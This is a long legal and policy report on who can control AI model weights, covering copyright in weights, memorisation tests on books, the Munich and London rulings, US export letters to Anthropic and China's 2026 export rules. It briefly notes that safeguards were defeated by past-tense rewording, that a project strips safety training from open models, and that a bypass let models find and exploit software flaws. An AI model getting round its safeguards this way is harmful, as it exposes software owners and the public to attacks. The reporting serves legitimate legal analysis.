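Open weights have no such lock, but developers usually train their models to refuse certain requests. A company could try to argue that this training is itself a lock because it stops users from extracting copyrighted works the model has memorised. But in 2024 the Copyright Office took the position that getting around a model's safeguards is not circumvention, so researchers didn't need an exemption to do it. These safeguards are also fragile, and users have sometimes defeated them just by putting a request in the past tense. To make the argument, the company would also have to admit that its model contains copies of other people's works.

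### Licences without property

Most of the remaining control comes from licences. People who download Llama from Meta's official page must click to accept its terms, and American courts generally enforce agreements made this way. But many people download copies of open-weight models that someone else has uploaded. They do so without agreeing to anything, and the uploader may have changed or removed the terms.

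Ordinary open-source licences avoid this problem by relying on copyright. The owner gives everyone permission to copy a program on certain conditions, such as crediting its author. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), the Federal Circuit held that someone who ignores such a condition can be liable for copyright infringement, because they no longer have permission to copy. This works even against a stranger who never accepted the licence. If nobody owns copyright in the weights, the stranger doesn't need permission, and the developer can sue only those who made a contract with it. The developer would also have to prove its losses from the breach, because it couldn't claim the fixed damages that copyright law offers.

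Even a valid contract may not be enforceable, because copyright law can preempt contract claims too. In *ProCD*, Judge Easterbrook held that copyright law did not preempt a contract restricting the use of telephone listings, because the contract bound only its parties. The Second Circuit took a different approach in *ML Genius v. Google* (2022). Genius ran a website of song lyrics that it didn't own, and it accused Google of copying them in breach of the site's terms. The court rejected the claim because it was an attempt to control copying, which copyright law governs.

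Henderson and Lemley apply this reasoning to the main kinds of licence term:

| Licence term | Chance of surviving a preemption challenge |
|---|---|
| No building of competing models | Poor in most courts, partly because it restricts competition |
| No commercial use | Good in courts that follow *ProCD*, doubtful in the Second Circuit |
| No harmful uses, such as impersonating people | Better, because the term concerns what people do with the model, not copying |

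A term that forbids people to redistribute the weights is similar to the one Genius tried to enforce, so it would probably be vulnerable to preemption in the Second Circuit. If so, a developer could more easily stop a licensee from using the model to impersonate someone than from giving the weights to someone else.

Courts have had no chance to test these predictions. Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had sued for damages or an injunction over its model terms, and none appears to have done so since. Douyin's case wasn't about model terms, because Yiruike had never accepted a licence. Recording Law's *AI Model Licensing* reports that in March 2026 the coding tool Cursor was criticised for using the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 without crediting it, and the Japanese company Rakuten was criticised for removing the licence file from DeepSeek V3. Neither dispute seems to have led to a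 lawsuit.

AI companies have a reason not to sue over their model licences. Many trained their models on text from websites whose terms forbade it, so they benefit when courts refuse to enforce such terms. A company that sued over its own licence could lose and weaken every other developer's licence, or win and help the websites suing AI companies.

Policymakers have nevertheless counted on these licences. Meta told NTIA in 2024 that its licence for Llama 2 prohibited certain high-risk uses, and NTIA's report raised the possibility of a government agency approving licences before developers release their weights. California's AI Transparency Act goes further and requires some licences to include particular terms. Such a law can require a company to include a term, but it doesn't give the company a property right in the weights that would let it enforce the term against people who never agreed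 to the licence.

Companies can still get model weights taken down without going to court. Heretic is a project that removes safety training from open-weight models. In 2026 it took down its altered versions of Llama after receiving a legal notice on Meta's behalf, according to Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc*. AI Productivity's *Meta Sends Legal Notice to Heretic, an Open-Source LLM Project* noted that neither side fully disclosed the notice's legal claims. Heretic complied immediately, so Meta never had to show that it owned the weights.

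## Can authors whose works trained a model block its distribution?

Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model that Meta released in 2024, can reproduce nearly all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. Meta may not own the weights, but J.K. Rowling owns the copyright in the book. If the weights contain a copy of the book, anyone who shares the weights is also distributing the book, and a court could order them to stop, whether or not they accepted a licence.

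Authors usually complain that a company copied their works to train a model. Those copies stay on the company's computers, so the company could lose such a case, pay damages and go on distributing the model. To stop the distribution, an author generally has to show that some of the work is still in the weights. Courts in London and Munich considered whether weights can contain copies of training works in November 2025 and reached different conclusions. No American court appears to have decided the question.

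### Measuring what a model has memorised

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. It learns only general patterns from most of its training data, but it learns some passages exactly, especially those that appear many times. Researchers call this memorisation, and they use the term "extraction" for getting a memorised passage back out of the model.

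*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection that Meta and others had used for training. It gave each model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage and calculated the probability that the model would continue with exactly the next 50. It repeated this with passages starting every ten characters through the whole book. *The Great Gatsby* had about 27,000 of these overlapping passages.

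The probability of the whole continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

This product shrinks quickly. A model that gives each correct token a probability of 90% has only a 0.5% chance of getting all 50 right. Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as extracted if p was at least 0.1%, or one success in a thousand tries. Meeting that threshold takes an average of about 87% per token, which a model hardly ever reaches on text it hasn't memorised. They also ran the test on books published after Meta had finished collecting Llama's training data, and only copyright notices and popular quotations passed. The most likely passage in one of the novels had a probability of about one in ten quadrillion.

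The results for books in the training data varied enormously. This table gives the share of two books that a model could reproduce, passage by passage, with at least the stated probability:

| Model | Book | 1% or more | 10% or more | 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
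| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |

Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of passages picked at random from Books3, but nearly all of George Orwell's *1984*. When Cooper and colleagues gave the model only the first few words of the first chapter of *Harry Potter*, it produced a nearly perfect copy of the book.

Only half of the 200 books were picked at random, and many of the others were chosen because they were popular, so the sample doesn't represent books in general. But a copyright case is about a particular work, and an average is weak evidence about any one book. An author has to test their own book on the model in question. Anyone who wants to sue on behalf of all authors at once also has a problem, because most of those authors would turn out to have little or nothing in the weights.

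### Song lyrics in Munich

GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs. OpenAI argued that its models learn from their training data without storing it. On November 11, 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA on almost all of its claims.

The judges could not see directly what the models contained, so they compared the lyrics in the training data with what ChatGPT produced. PwC's *LG München* explains that they ruled out coincidence because the lyrics were too long and complex, and concluded that the lyrics had to be in the weights in some form. European law gives authors control over copies made "by any means and in any form", and the court held that this included a copy spread across a model's parameters.

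OpenAI also relied on an exception for text and data mining, which lets people copy works to analyse them automatically unless the owner has opted out. According to Förster (2026), the court accepted that the exception could cover copying works to prepare training data, but not memorised lyrics, because storing a whole text in a model goes beyond analysing it.

IRIS reports that the court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the nine lyrics, both in the model and in its answers, or face fines of up to €250,000 for each violation. According to a case summary, *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, the part of the order about storage covered equipment in Germany. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* notes that the judges knew a company can't easily remove a text from a trained model, but held that OpenAI was still responsible for preventing further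 infringement.

OpenAI hosted the models in the case, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so it could comply by filtering their answers and keeping the models on servers outside Germany. A developer that had published its weights could do neither for copies that other people had already downloaded.

### Photographs in London

A week earlier, the English High Court had ruled on Stable Diffusion, Stability AI's open-weight image generator. Getty Images, which licenses photographs, had also sued over the training. It dropped that claim during the trial because, as Tobitt (2025) reports, it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK.

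That left a claim about distribution. British law forbids people to import or distribute an "infringing copy" of a work if they know, or have reason to believe, that it is one. Getty said the Stable Diffusion model was such a copy. It relied on a definition in the statute, under which an imported article is an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that making Stable Diffusion in the UK would have infringed because training the model involved copying Getty's photographs. According to Burges Salmon, Getty did not claim that the weights contained the photographs.

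Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that an "article" could be intangible, like a file of weights, but held that an article can't be an infringing copy if it has never contained a copy. She found that the model weights were purely the product of patterns learned in training and, as IRIS quotes her, "are not themselves an infringing copy".

The claimants in the two cases tried to prove different things, although the rulings are often treated as opposites. GEMA showed the court lyrics that the model had output and asked it to infer that the model contained them. Getty didn't try to prove that the weights stored its photographs, so Smith didn't have to decide what would follow if they did hold a recognisable one. Stable Diffusion has memorised a few of its training images. In 2023 Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher, and colleagues used it to generate 175 million pictures from the captions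 of the images that appeared most often in its training data, and recovered about a hundred near-copies.

The courts still disagree somewhat. Smith treated learned patterns as different from a copy, while the Munich judges thought that patterns precise enough to regenerate a text were a copy of it. But Managing IP's *Mining the copyright aspects of Getty Images v Stability AI* reads the English ruling as protecting only models that don't store the works. An English author with results like those for *Harry Potter* would have a much better case than Getty did.

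### The appeals, and an order against offering a model

In December 2025 Smith gave Getty permission to appeal, calling the point "both novel and important", according to CMS's *Getty Images v Stability AI*. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* (2026) reported that the Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in the second week of November 2026. The court does not seem to have ruled yet. A win for Getty would give authors far more power than the Munich ruling does, because the way a developer trained a model could make it an infringing copy in Britain even if the model had memorised nothing. Authors would only have to prove that their works were in the training data and that the distributor had reason to know the model was infringing.

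OpenAI also appealed in December 2025, according to MME (2026), and the appeal was still pending in August 2026, according to Bristows' *GEMA v Suno* (2026). On July 31, 2026, the same Munich judges went further when they ruled on GEMA's claim against Suno, an AI music generator, over the music of six songs. GEMA's staff had entered each song's lyrics, title and style into Suno, without describing the melody, and compared the results with the originals.

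PPC Land reports that GEMA needed four attempts to reproduce one song with Suno's model and 176 to reproduce another, "Atemlos durch die Nacht". Suno argued that GEMA had caused the similarity itself by prompting repeatedly. The court disagreed because the prompts were simple and the tune came from the model. One success in 176 attempts is about 0.6%, which would also have passed the threshold Cooper and colleagues used, although they required an exact match and the court required only a recognisable one.

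The court told Suno to stop using the songs for training, storing them in the model, offering that model in Germany and distributing adaptations of the songs. The ban on offering the model seems to be the closest any court has come to letting authors block a model's distribution. It covers only versions that contain the six songs, and the judges stressed that some models don't memorise their training data. Suno can still appeal.

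The court found that Suno, which hosts its model, was making copies in Germany by keeping the model on servers there. The same reasoning would seem to apply to published weights, because someone who downloads an open-weight model to a computer in Germany also puts a copy there, along with whatever the model has memorised. GEMA does not appear to have sued anyone for this.

The EU's Court of Justice could settle the matter for all member states, but it may not do so soon. Its first case about generative AI involves Like Company, a Hungarian publisher that is suing Google over the Gemini chatbot. On November 3, Advocate General Szpunar advised the judges that the questions about training were inadmissible (*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 2026). He saw nothing to suggest that Google had trained Gemini on the publisher's articles, and he did not consider training an "online use" of them,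 which is what the publisher's right covers. The judges don't have to follow his advice, but if they do, they can decide the case without saying whether a model contains copies.

### What American judges have decided about models

The US Copyright Act defines a copy as an object in which someone has fixed a work "by any method now known or later developed", so that people can perceive or reproduce it, directly or with a machine. A hard drive holding Llama 3.1 70B seems to be a copy of *Harry Potter* under that definition. In May 2025 the Copyright Office took a similar view in a pre-publication report on AI training, which courts don't have to follow. The Office thought there was a strong argument that, where a model has memorised protected expression, copying its weights infringes copyright unless a defence applies, even if the person copying them had nothing to do with the training.

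The usual defence is fair use. Two federal judges in San Francisco accepted it for training in June 2025, but neither had to decide whether it covers distributing a model that has memorised a book.

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, thirteen authors sued over Llama, at first claiming that the models were themselves adaptations of their books. Judge Vince Chhabria dismissed that claim in 2023 as "nonsensical", reasoning that nobody could see a set of weights as a reworking of a novel. In 2025 he held that Meta's training was fair use, mainly because the authors had so little evidence that it hurt the market for their books. Their own expert could not get Llama to output more than about 50 words of any of the books. This fits the tests by Cooper and colleagues, since *Sandman Slim*, the novel in the table that Llama had hardly memorised, is by Richard Kadrey, the first-named plaintiff. Chhabria stressed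 that his ruling bound only those thirteen authors, so it does little to stop a suit by someone whose book Llama has memorised.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup assumed for the sake of argument that Anthropic's models held compressed copies of the books, and still held that the training was fair use. But the authors did not claim that any of this text had reached users, and Anthropic filtered the models' output to prevent that. A company that publishes its weights can't rely on such a filter. Cooper and colleagues expect the fair-use analysis to be different for open weights, because the developer gives its copy to outsiders. The case therefore helps the makers of hosted models more than Meta. Alsup also held that Anthropic had no right to build a library of pirated books. The company settled for at least $1.5 billion and agreed to destroy the pirated files, but it kept the models.

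In *Andersen v. Stability AI*, artists challenge distribution more directly, arguing that distributing Stable Diffusion amounts to distributing their pictures. Judge William Orrick allowed the claim to proceed in August 2024.

Fair use now looks less secure than it did in 2025. In September 2026 a federal appeals court rejected the defence in Thomson Reuters' case against Ross Intelligence (Music Business Worldwide, *US appeals court rejects 'fair use' defense over AI training*, 2026). Ross had copied Thomson Reuters' legal material to train a competing search tool. The ruling concerns copying for training, so an author who wants to stop a model's distribution would still have to show what is in the weights.

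### Destroying a model

Under section 503 of the Copyright Act, judges can impound copies during a case and order infringing copies destroyed. The section also covers printing plates, master tapes and "other articles by means of which such copies may be reproduced". An author could therefore argue that a model's weights are a copy of the book or, failing that, equipment for making copies of it.

When the *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, it asked the court to order the destruction of every GPT model and training set that incorporated its articles. No court appears to have ordered anyone to destroy a model's weights because of copyright infringement.

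Section 503 allows a judge to order destruction but doesn't require it, and a judge might hesitate because a model that has memorised a few dozen books can also do many things that have nothing to do with them. With a hosted model, the judge could order the company to filter its output or pay for a licence. With open weights, the judge can either make the developer pay and let the distribution go on, or order it to withdraw the file. The developer could train a replacement without the book, but people could go on using the old version.

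The closest precedents come from the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, which has made several companies delete models built on data they should not have used:

- In 2021 the photo app Everalbum had to delete face-recognition models it had developed with users' photographs.
- In 2022 WW, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to destroy any algorithms it had derived from data collected illegally from children. A federal court entered that order.
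- In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to delete facial images and any algorithms developed from them, and to tell other companies that had received the images to do the same.

These orders are a weak guide to what would happen in a copyright case. They rest on privacy and consumer law, and the companies agreed to them. The companies also kept the models to themselves or shared them with a few business partners, rather than putting them online for anyone to download.

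### Why a takedown notice fits this claim badly

Suing is slow, so an author might prefer to send a takedown notice to the site that hosts the weights. In 2023, a Danish anti-piracy group used this approach to get the main host of the Books3 dataset to remove it. There was little to dispute, because anyone could open the files and read the books.

A host can't find *Harry Potter* by reading a weights file, so it would have to run the model or trust the author's word that the book is in there. The test doesn't take much computing. Cooper and colleagues used 394 days of computing on a single chip for more than 3,000 experiments, or about three hours each. An author with some technical help could run the test and attach the results to a takedown notice. But a notice is supposed to be for clear cases, and the sender must honestly consider whether the use is fair, which is still unsettled for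 memorised text in open weights. The person who uploaded the model can also contest the notice, and the file then goes back up unless the author sues.

A successful takedown notice could also let one novelist remove a model that thousands of people use for other things. But it would cover only the files it named, and people often make compressed and retrained versions of popular models. These versions can differ in how much they have memorised. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 had memorised far less than the 70-billion-parameter version, so proving that one file contains a book doesn't prove that another does.

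## How have the United States and China applied export rules to AI models?

Export rules apply to a model whether or not anyone owns its weights and regardless of what the weights have memorised, so they avoid most of the problems that developers and authors face under copyright. But governments wrote these rules for things that cross a border, and most foreign users of AI query a hosted model without receiving its weights. In 2026 the United States treated answering those queries as an export, while China proposed rules that do not cover it.

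### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department announced the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. Most of it was about chips, limiting how many advanced chips companies could send to most countries and treating 18 close allies more generously. It also added a class of controlled technology, 4E091, for model weights, which no American export rule had listed before.

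Class 4E091 covered models whose developers had used at least 10^26 operations to train them. An operation is a single calculation, such as one multiplication. Researchers usually estimate the total with a simple formula:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, or 38% of the threshold. Llama 3.1 was among the largest open-weight models of the time, so the rule was aimed mostly at models that companies had not yet released.

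The department wanted to keep the strongest models from people who might use them to develop weapons of mass destruction, attack computer networks or run mass surveillance. A developer would have needed a licence to send the weights of these models abroad, unless it was based in one of the allied countries and met security conditions. The rule also covered some weights that companies trained outside the United States on advanced American chips.

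The rule did not cover open-weight models. The department reasoned that their economic and social benefits outweighed their risks for the time being, and that they were less capable than the best closed models. A developer would therefore have needed a licence to sell a copy of its weights to one company in India, but not to post them on a website for everyone. Few companies would give away a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars just to avoid applying for a licence, but this meant that the rule relied on developers' commercial interests to keep the most powerful weights private.

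The rule also did not cover closed models weaker than the best open-weight model, since there is little point in keeping a model from people who can download a better one. Each time someone published a stronger open-weight model, the rule would have stopped covering some closed models. Presumably a Chinese company could have ended the licence requirement for some American models by publishing a stronger open-weight model.

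The rule was never put into practice. On May 13, 2025, two days before most companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* quotes the department's complaint that the rule "would have stifled American innovation".

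The department had a policy of not enforcing the rule but had not formally repealed it. An agency normally has to publish a new rule to repeal an old one, and the repeal was still on the government's agenda for 2026. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes this non-enforcement policy more accurately than some other later accounts, including Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, which treat the rule as already rescinded, though in practice it was. So when the department decided to restrict two AI models in June 2026, its regulations still contained a class for model weights that it had promised not to use. The class would not have helped much anyway, because it covered sending the weights abroad but not letting a model answer questions from foreigners.

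### The letter to Anthropic

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary process for AI companies to work with the government on releasing their most advanced models. Ten days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a binding order requiring a licence for any export of two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including release to a foreign person anywhere in the world.

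Lutnick's order was an is-informed letter, a notice telling one company that it needs a licence for a specified export. The Commerce Department regularly sends these letters to companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China. It doesn't have to consult the public first, and it doesn't publish them. In August 2022, for example, it told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its two most powerful AI chips to China, and two months later it issued a public rule for the whole industry. According to Just Security, the breadth of the Anthropic letter was unprecedented, since such letters usually deal with particular customers.

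The department didn't explain itself publicly at the time. According to press reports summarised by Mayer Brown, an American company had told senior officials about a way around the models' safeguards. A user who got past the safeguards could have the models find unknown security flaws in software and write working code to exploit them. Anthropic replied that the weaknesses in its safeguards were minor and that other companies' models had them too. Because the Department of War had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, some observers suspected that the government was singling the company out.

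The letter covered foreign persons, but Anthropic switched off both models for everyone. It said it could not block only foreign persons at such short notice.

Under the EAR, a foreign person is roughly anyone who is not an American citizen, a permanent resident or a refugee, and any company not incorporated in the United States. An internet address shows approximately where a user is, but not whether they are a foreign person. A Canadian on a work visa in Boston counts as foreign, while an American on holiday in Paris does not. Many customers are also companies with staff of several nationalities, or run programs that pass on questions from their own customers. Anthropic would have had to check the citizenship or immigration status of people it had no direct dealings with. The Commerce Department can impose civil penalties for export violations without proving intent, so a company could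 be penalized for an honest mistake about a user's status.

The department then relaxed the order in stages. On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter allowing certain "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees to use Mythos 5. Anthropic said the partners were American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. The letter did not ease the restrictions on Fable 5. On the same day OpenAI released its next models only to a small group of partners at the government's request, though it had received no such order publicly. The Commerce Department lifted the licence requirement on June 30, and Anthropic restored both models the next day.

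The shutdown lasted 19 days, and some of Anthropic's competitors took advantage of it. Fortune (2026) reported that the Chinese company Z.ai told customers that frontier intelligence should not be "subject to withdrawal by a handful of rules at any moment".

### The two provisions in the letter

Bloomberg published the letter on June 16, so lawyers could see which laws the department was relying on. It cited two.

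One was section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the EAR. It lets the department set interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security, and it specifically mentions informing a person that they need a licence, which supports the choice of a letter. But the provision applies to technology that the government has identified through an interagency process that must include public notice and comment. The government gave no public notice about Fable 5 or Mythos 5 before the letter arrived.

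The other was section 744.22(b) of the EAR, which lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will end up with a military intelligence service in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Mayer Brown thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave this risk a factual basis. The provision also covers diversion, so the department could argue that a Russian agency might get access through a customer in a friendly country.

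Even so, that risk does not easily justify requiring a licence for every foreign person. The letter did not specify which uses by military intelligence it was meant to prevent. By the department's reasoning, almost any useful product that foreigners can buy could need a licence for every country, because someone could always pass it on.

### Is answering a prompt an export?

Both provisions let the department control exports, so neither covers the use of a hosted model if that use is not an export. The letter covered sending or taking the models out of the United States and releasing them to a foreign person. A company that copies its weights to a data centre in Ireland is exporting them in the ordinary sense, provided the rules apply to the weights at all. Letting a foreign engineer in California work directly with the weights is probably a deemed export. The lawyer Alan Rozenshtein, quoted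 in Harvard Law Review, calls the weights "the actual technology item itself".

The dispute is about customers, who see only the model's replies and never its weights, architecture or source code. Under the EAR, a release has to reveal technology or source code to a foreign person. When the Commerce Department revised its definitions in 2016, it explained that seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release, and neither is theoretical or potential access to technology. It had also told companies, in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that letting foreigners use software over the internet was not an export if they received no technology or source code. Cloud companies built their businesses on those opinions, which were still on the department's website when it wrote to Anthropic.

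The department's best answer is probably distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Someone who sends a model enough questions can use the answers to build a model with some of the same abilities, which would mean the provider has handed over part of what makes its model valuable. Anthropic would find this argument awkward to dismiss because it has repeatedly accused Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of distillation.

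But the deemed-export rule leaves out object code, even though a skilled programmer can work backwards from it to something like the source code. Harvard Law Review argues that if handing over a program doesn't count as a release just because someone might reverse engineer it, answering a question shouldn't count as one just because someone might distill the model. The comparison favours Anthropic because someone with the object code has the whole program, while someone who asks a model a few questions has only its replies. The comparison is weaker for customers who send millions of prompts to copy the model, but a narrower order could have dealt with them.

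Rozenshtein has suggested another argument, based on the model's output rather than the model itself. The EAR control information needed to develop certain items, including tools for breaking into computers. If a model gave a foreign user such information, the reply could be controlled technology, and the provider would plainly have released it. This seems the most promising theory for the government, but it does not fit the letter the government sent. The letter named the models but no type of reply, and it did not specify which controlled items the replies might help someone develop. Most replies from Fable 5 presumably had nothing to do with hacking.

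A model also may not count as "technology". The EAR's definition covers information required to develop, produce or use something else, which was not identified in the letter. The definition lists "models" as a form that technology can take, but according to Mayer Brown, the word has been there since at least 1996, when it can't have meant this kind of model.

Congress has been considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the department regulate remote access to items under the EAR. Critics of the letter point out that the bill would be largely unnecessary if the department already had that power. This is fair but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass a law to settle doubt about an existing power.

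Anthropic might also have argued that its model fell under the published exclusion. Harvard Law Review describes this as plausible for software that so many people use. The argument seems wrong on the usual understanding of a hosted model, because Anthropic had published access to Fable 5 but not its weights. It is stronger if the department is right about access and every reply releases part of the model. The exclusion covers subscriptions that anyone can buy, so Anthropic would arguably have been publishing the model to all its subscribers. Its terms of service would still have been an obstacle, because they restrict what customers may do with the replies and the exclusion is for material that people are free to pass on.

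The department had the weaker case on ordinary customers, because it would have needed a court to depart from the text of the deemed-export rule, the department's own explanation of that text and three of the department's own opinions. It may well have had the power to stop Anthropic from giving the weights to foreigners, but Anthropic wasn't offering them to anybody.

### The lawsuit of June 23

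Anthropic did not sue, but its customer Legion LegalTech, a legal software company that used Fable 5, did. The company is American but has developers in Canada, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*. It asked the federal court in Washington, D.C., to strike down the letter, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its powers under the statute.

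Legion also argued that the model and its replies were "informational materials". The emergency law that the Treasury uses for sanctions bars the President from restricting trade in such materials. That ban would have given Legion a strong defence against a sanctions order, but the letter's legal basis was the Export Control Reform Act, which has no equivalent ban.

Another obstacle to the case was the exemption from ordinary court review that had already defeated the states' challenge to the gun-file rules. Courts can still hear claims that an agency acted entirely outside its statute, but they rarely accept them unless the agency's error is very clear.

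No court appears to have ruled on the dispute. The department lifted the requirement a week after Legion sued, which left little for a judge to block, and courts usually dismiss a case once the challenged order has been lifted. Whether access is an export therefore remains as unsettled as it was before the letter, and the department has not retracted its position on that question.

That uncertainty may matter more than the 19 days. Mayer Brown warned that the same reasoning could apply to any company whose AI products foreigners use over the internet, especially those that sell tools for finding security flaws. The firm suggested that the department could instead publish a technical description of the models that concern it, under the EAR's temporary classification for new items. Companies would then at least know in advance whether they needed a licence.

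### China's Announcement No. 48

Since 2001, China has had a list of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. In 2020, while the United States was trying to force TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app, China added the kind of algorithm that recommends videos on TikTok to the list, which gave Beijing a say in the sale.

A similar problem came up with Manus, a Chinese company that became famous in early 2025 for an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks with little supervision. According to *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (Rong, 2026), a magazine article about the new Chinese controls, Manus moved its headquarters and main staff to Singapore that summer, and in December Meta announced that it would buy the company for between $2 billion and $2.5 billion. Chinese authorities opened an investigation within two weeks and prohibited the purchase in April 2026. In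 August Manus said the deal was off.

According to OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips*, by July 2026 the Ministry of Commerce had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about wider controls that would limit foreigners' ability to download the companies' model weights, while still letting overseas customers use the models. This would have sharply changed Beijing's policy of supporting open-weight models, which the Jamestown Foundation, an American research group, describes as partly a hedge against American restrictions on computing power. Also in July, the Chinese company Moonshot published the full weights of a model that had beaten every rival in one blind test of coding.

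The ministry made its proposal jointly with the Ministry of Science and Technology on October 16, in Announcement No. 48. The announcement does two separate things, which news reports often treated as one.

The larger part is a draft that would add 40 technologies to the export list, 23 of them in AI and the rest in medicine and solar power. It would ban companies from exporting 14 of them and require a licence for the other 26. The public could comment until November 15, 2026. No company needs a licence under the revised list until the ministries put it into force.

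The smaller part took effect the same day. As China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) sets out, a company must now register on the ministry's website before exporting any of the 40 technologies, and the duty lasts until the revised list takes effect. It applies in four situations:

- the company transfers ownership of the technology to someone abroad,
- it licenses Chinese technology for use abroad,
- the technology's owner, or whoever controls it, changes to a foreign party, or
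- the ministry has told the company to register.

The third item looks like a response to Manus. A company must register an export even if it was already under way when the announcement came out. It must name the recipient and the country, describe the technology and its use, and estimate the price. The announcement does not require approval. A ministry spokesperson said the purpose was to find out what companies wanted to export and to guard against risks, according to CCTV News's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). But the ministry can stop a sale much more easily if it knows about it beforehand.

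### Which models the draft covers

Under the draft, a developer would need a licence to export the core technology of a large model that meets any one of three tests, as Rong describes them:

- training took at least 10^26 operations,
- the model has at least 2 trillion parameters, or
- its abilities rank among the top ten in the world.

The first figure is the same as in the AI Diffusion Rule, but the second covers models that the first would miss. Many large Chinese models use a design called a mixture of experts, in which only a small part of the model processes each token. For these models, the formula for training operations counts only the parameters in use. Moonshot's Kimi K2, from 2025, has about a trillion parameters but uses 32 billion of them at a time. Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens, which took about 3 × 10^24 operations, or 3% of the threshold. A model with 2 trillion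 parameters that used 50 billion at a time would meet the parameter test however little it was trained, but it would need more than 300 trillion training tokens to reach 10^26 operations, about twenty times as many tokens as Kimi K2 had.

The ranking test is the least predictable of the three. A model could fall under it because a competitor withdrew a product, or fall outside it because several competitors released better ones. It is also unclear how the ministry would settle disagreements between rankings. But the ranking test would cover a small model that turned out to be unusually good, which neither of the other tests can do.

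The draft has separate rules for some models and agents. Developers could not export a model trained on what Chinese law calls "core data", the most sensitive category, and would need a licence for one trained on the less sensitive "important data". The draft also sets technical thresholds for agents, such as the ability to coordinate 60 or more agents at once or to choose accurately among 200 outside tools. Both governments are worried about hacking. The draft would ban the export of AI technology for generating malicious code and restrict technology that helps people find security flaws, roughly the ability that had alarmed officials in Washington.

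Technology that is already public, through an open-source release or an academic paper, stays outside the controls. This makes a large difference to who needs a licence. Rong compared four leading Chinese models with the draft:

| Model | Parameters | Are the weights public? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | More than 2 trillion | Yes | Outside the controls |
| Qwen3.8-Max | More than 2 trillion | Yes, in an open version | The open version is outside the controls |
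| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion, but ranked in the top ten | Yes | Outside the controls |
| ERNIE 5.0 | More than 2 trillion | No | Needs a licence |

All four models meet at least one of the tests, and only the one whose developer kept the weights private would need a licence.

### Using a Chinese model from abroad

The ministry's spokesperson said that the deciding question is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. Xie and Huang (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, report for the state news agency Xinhua that a company does not need a licence to let foreigners use a restricted model through a website, an app or an API, which lets other programs send prompts to the model. The company does need a licence to install the model on servers abroad, but the licence is automatic if it uses its own overseas cloud, where it keeps control of the weights.

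The ministry also exempts light versions that run on a user's own device. This doesn't quite fit its general principle, because such a version puts weights on a phone or laptop in another country. Presumably the ministry thinks a model small enough for a phone no longer contains anything worth protecting, though developers make many small models by compressing or distilling large ones. The draft's thresholds are for the large models, so it is unclear how big a "light" version can be before the ministry treats it as an export of the original.

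### Does a first open release need a licence?

The exclusion for public technology covers weights that someone has already released. When a company decides to upload a new model for the first time, the weights are still private, so the exclusion doesn't yet cover them.

The ministry's explanation suggests that the company would need a licence but would get it more or less automatically. The spokesperson listed open-sourcing AI technology among the exports that qualify for automatic licences, and described the process with a phrase that means roughly "declare it and it can go". Automatic licences for open releases would be unnecessary if those releases needed no licence. Caixin interprets the draft the same way in *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026), with models that are already open falling outside the controls and future open releases getting automatic licences.

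The registration system already seems to work this way. On October 22, six days after the announcement, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), an article on ChinaTechNews.com, reports that they registered both to release models openly and to license them for use abroad. So at least two companies treated an open release as something they had to register. The CCTV-linked account also said that AI companies could continue business "as usual" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*).

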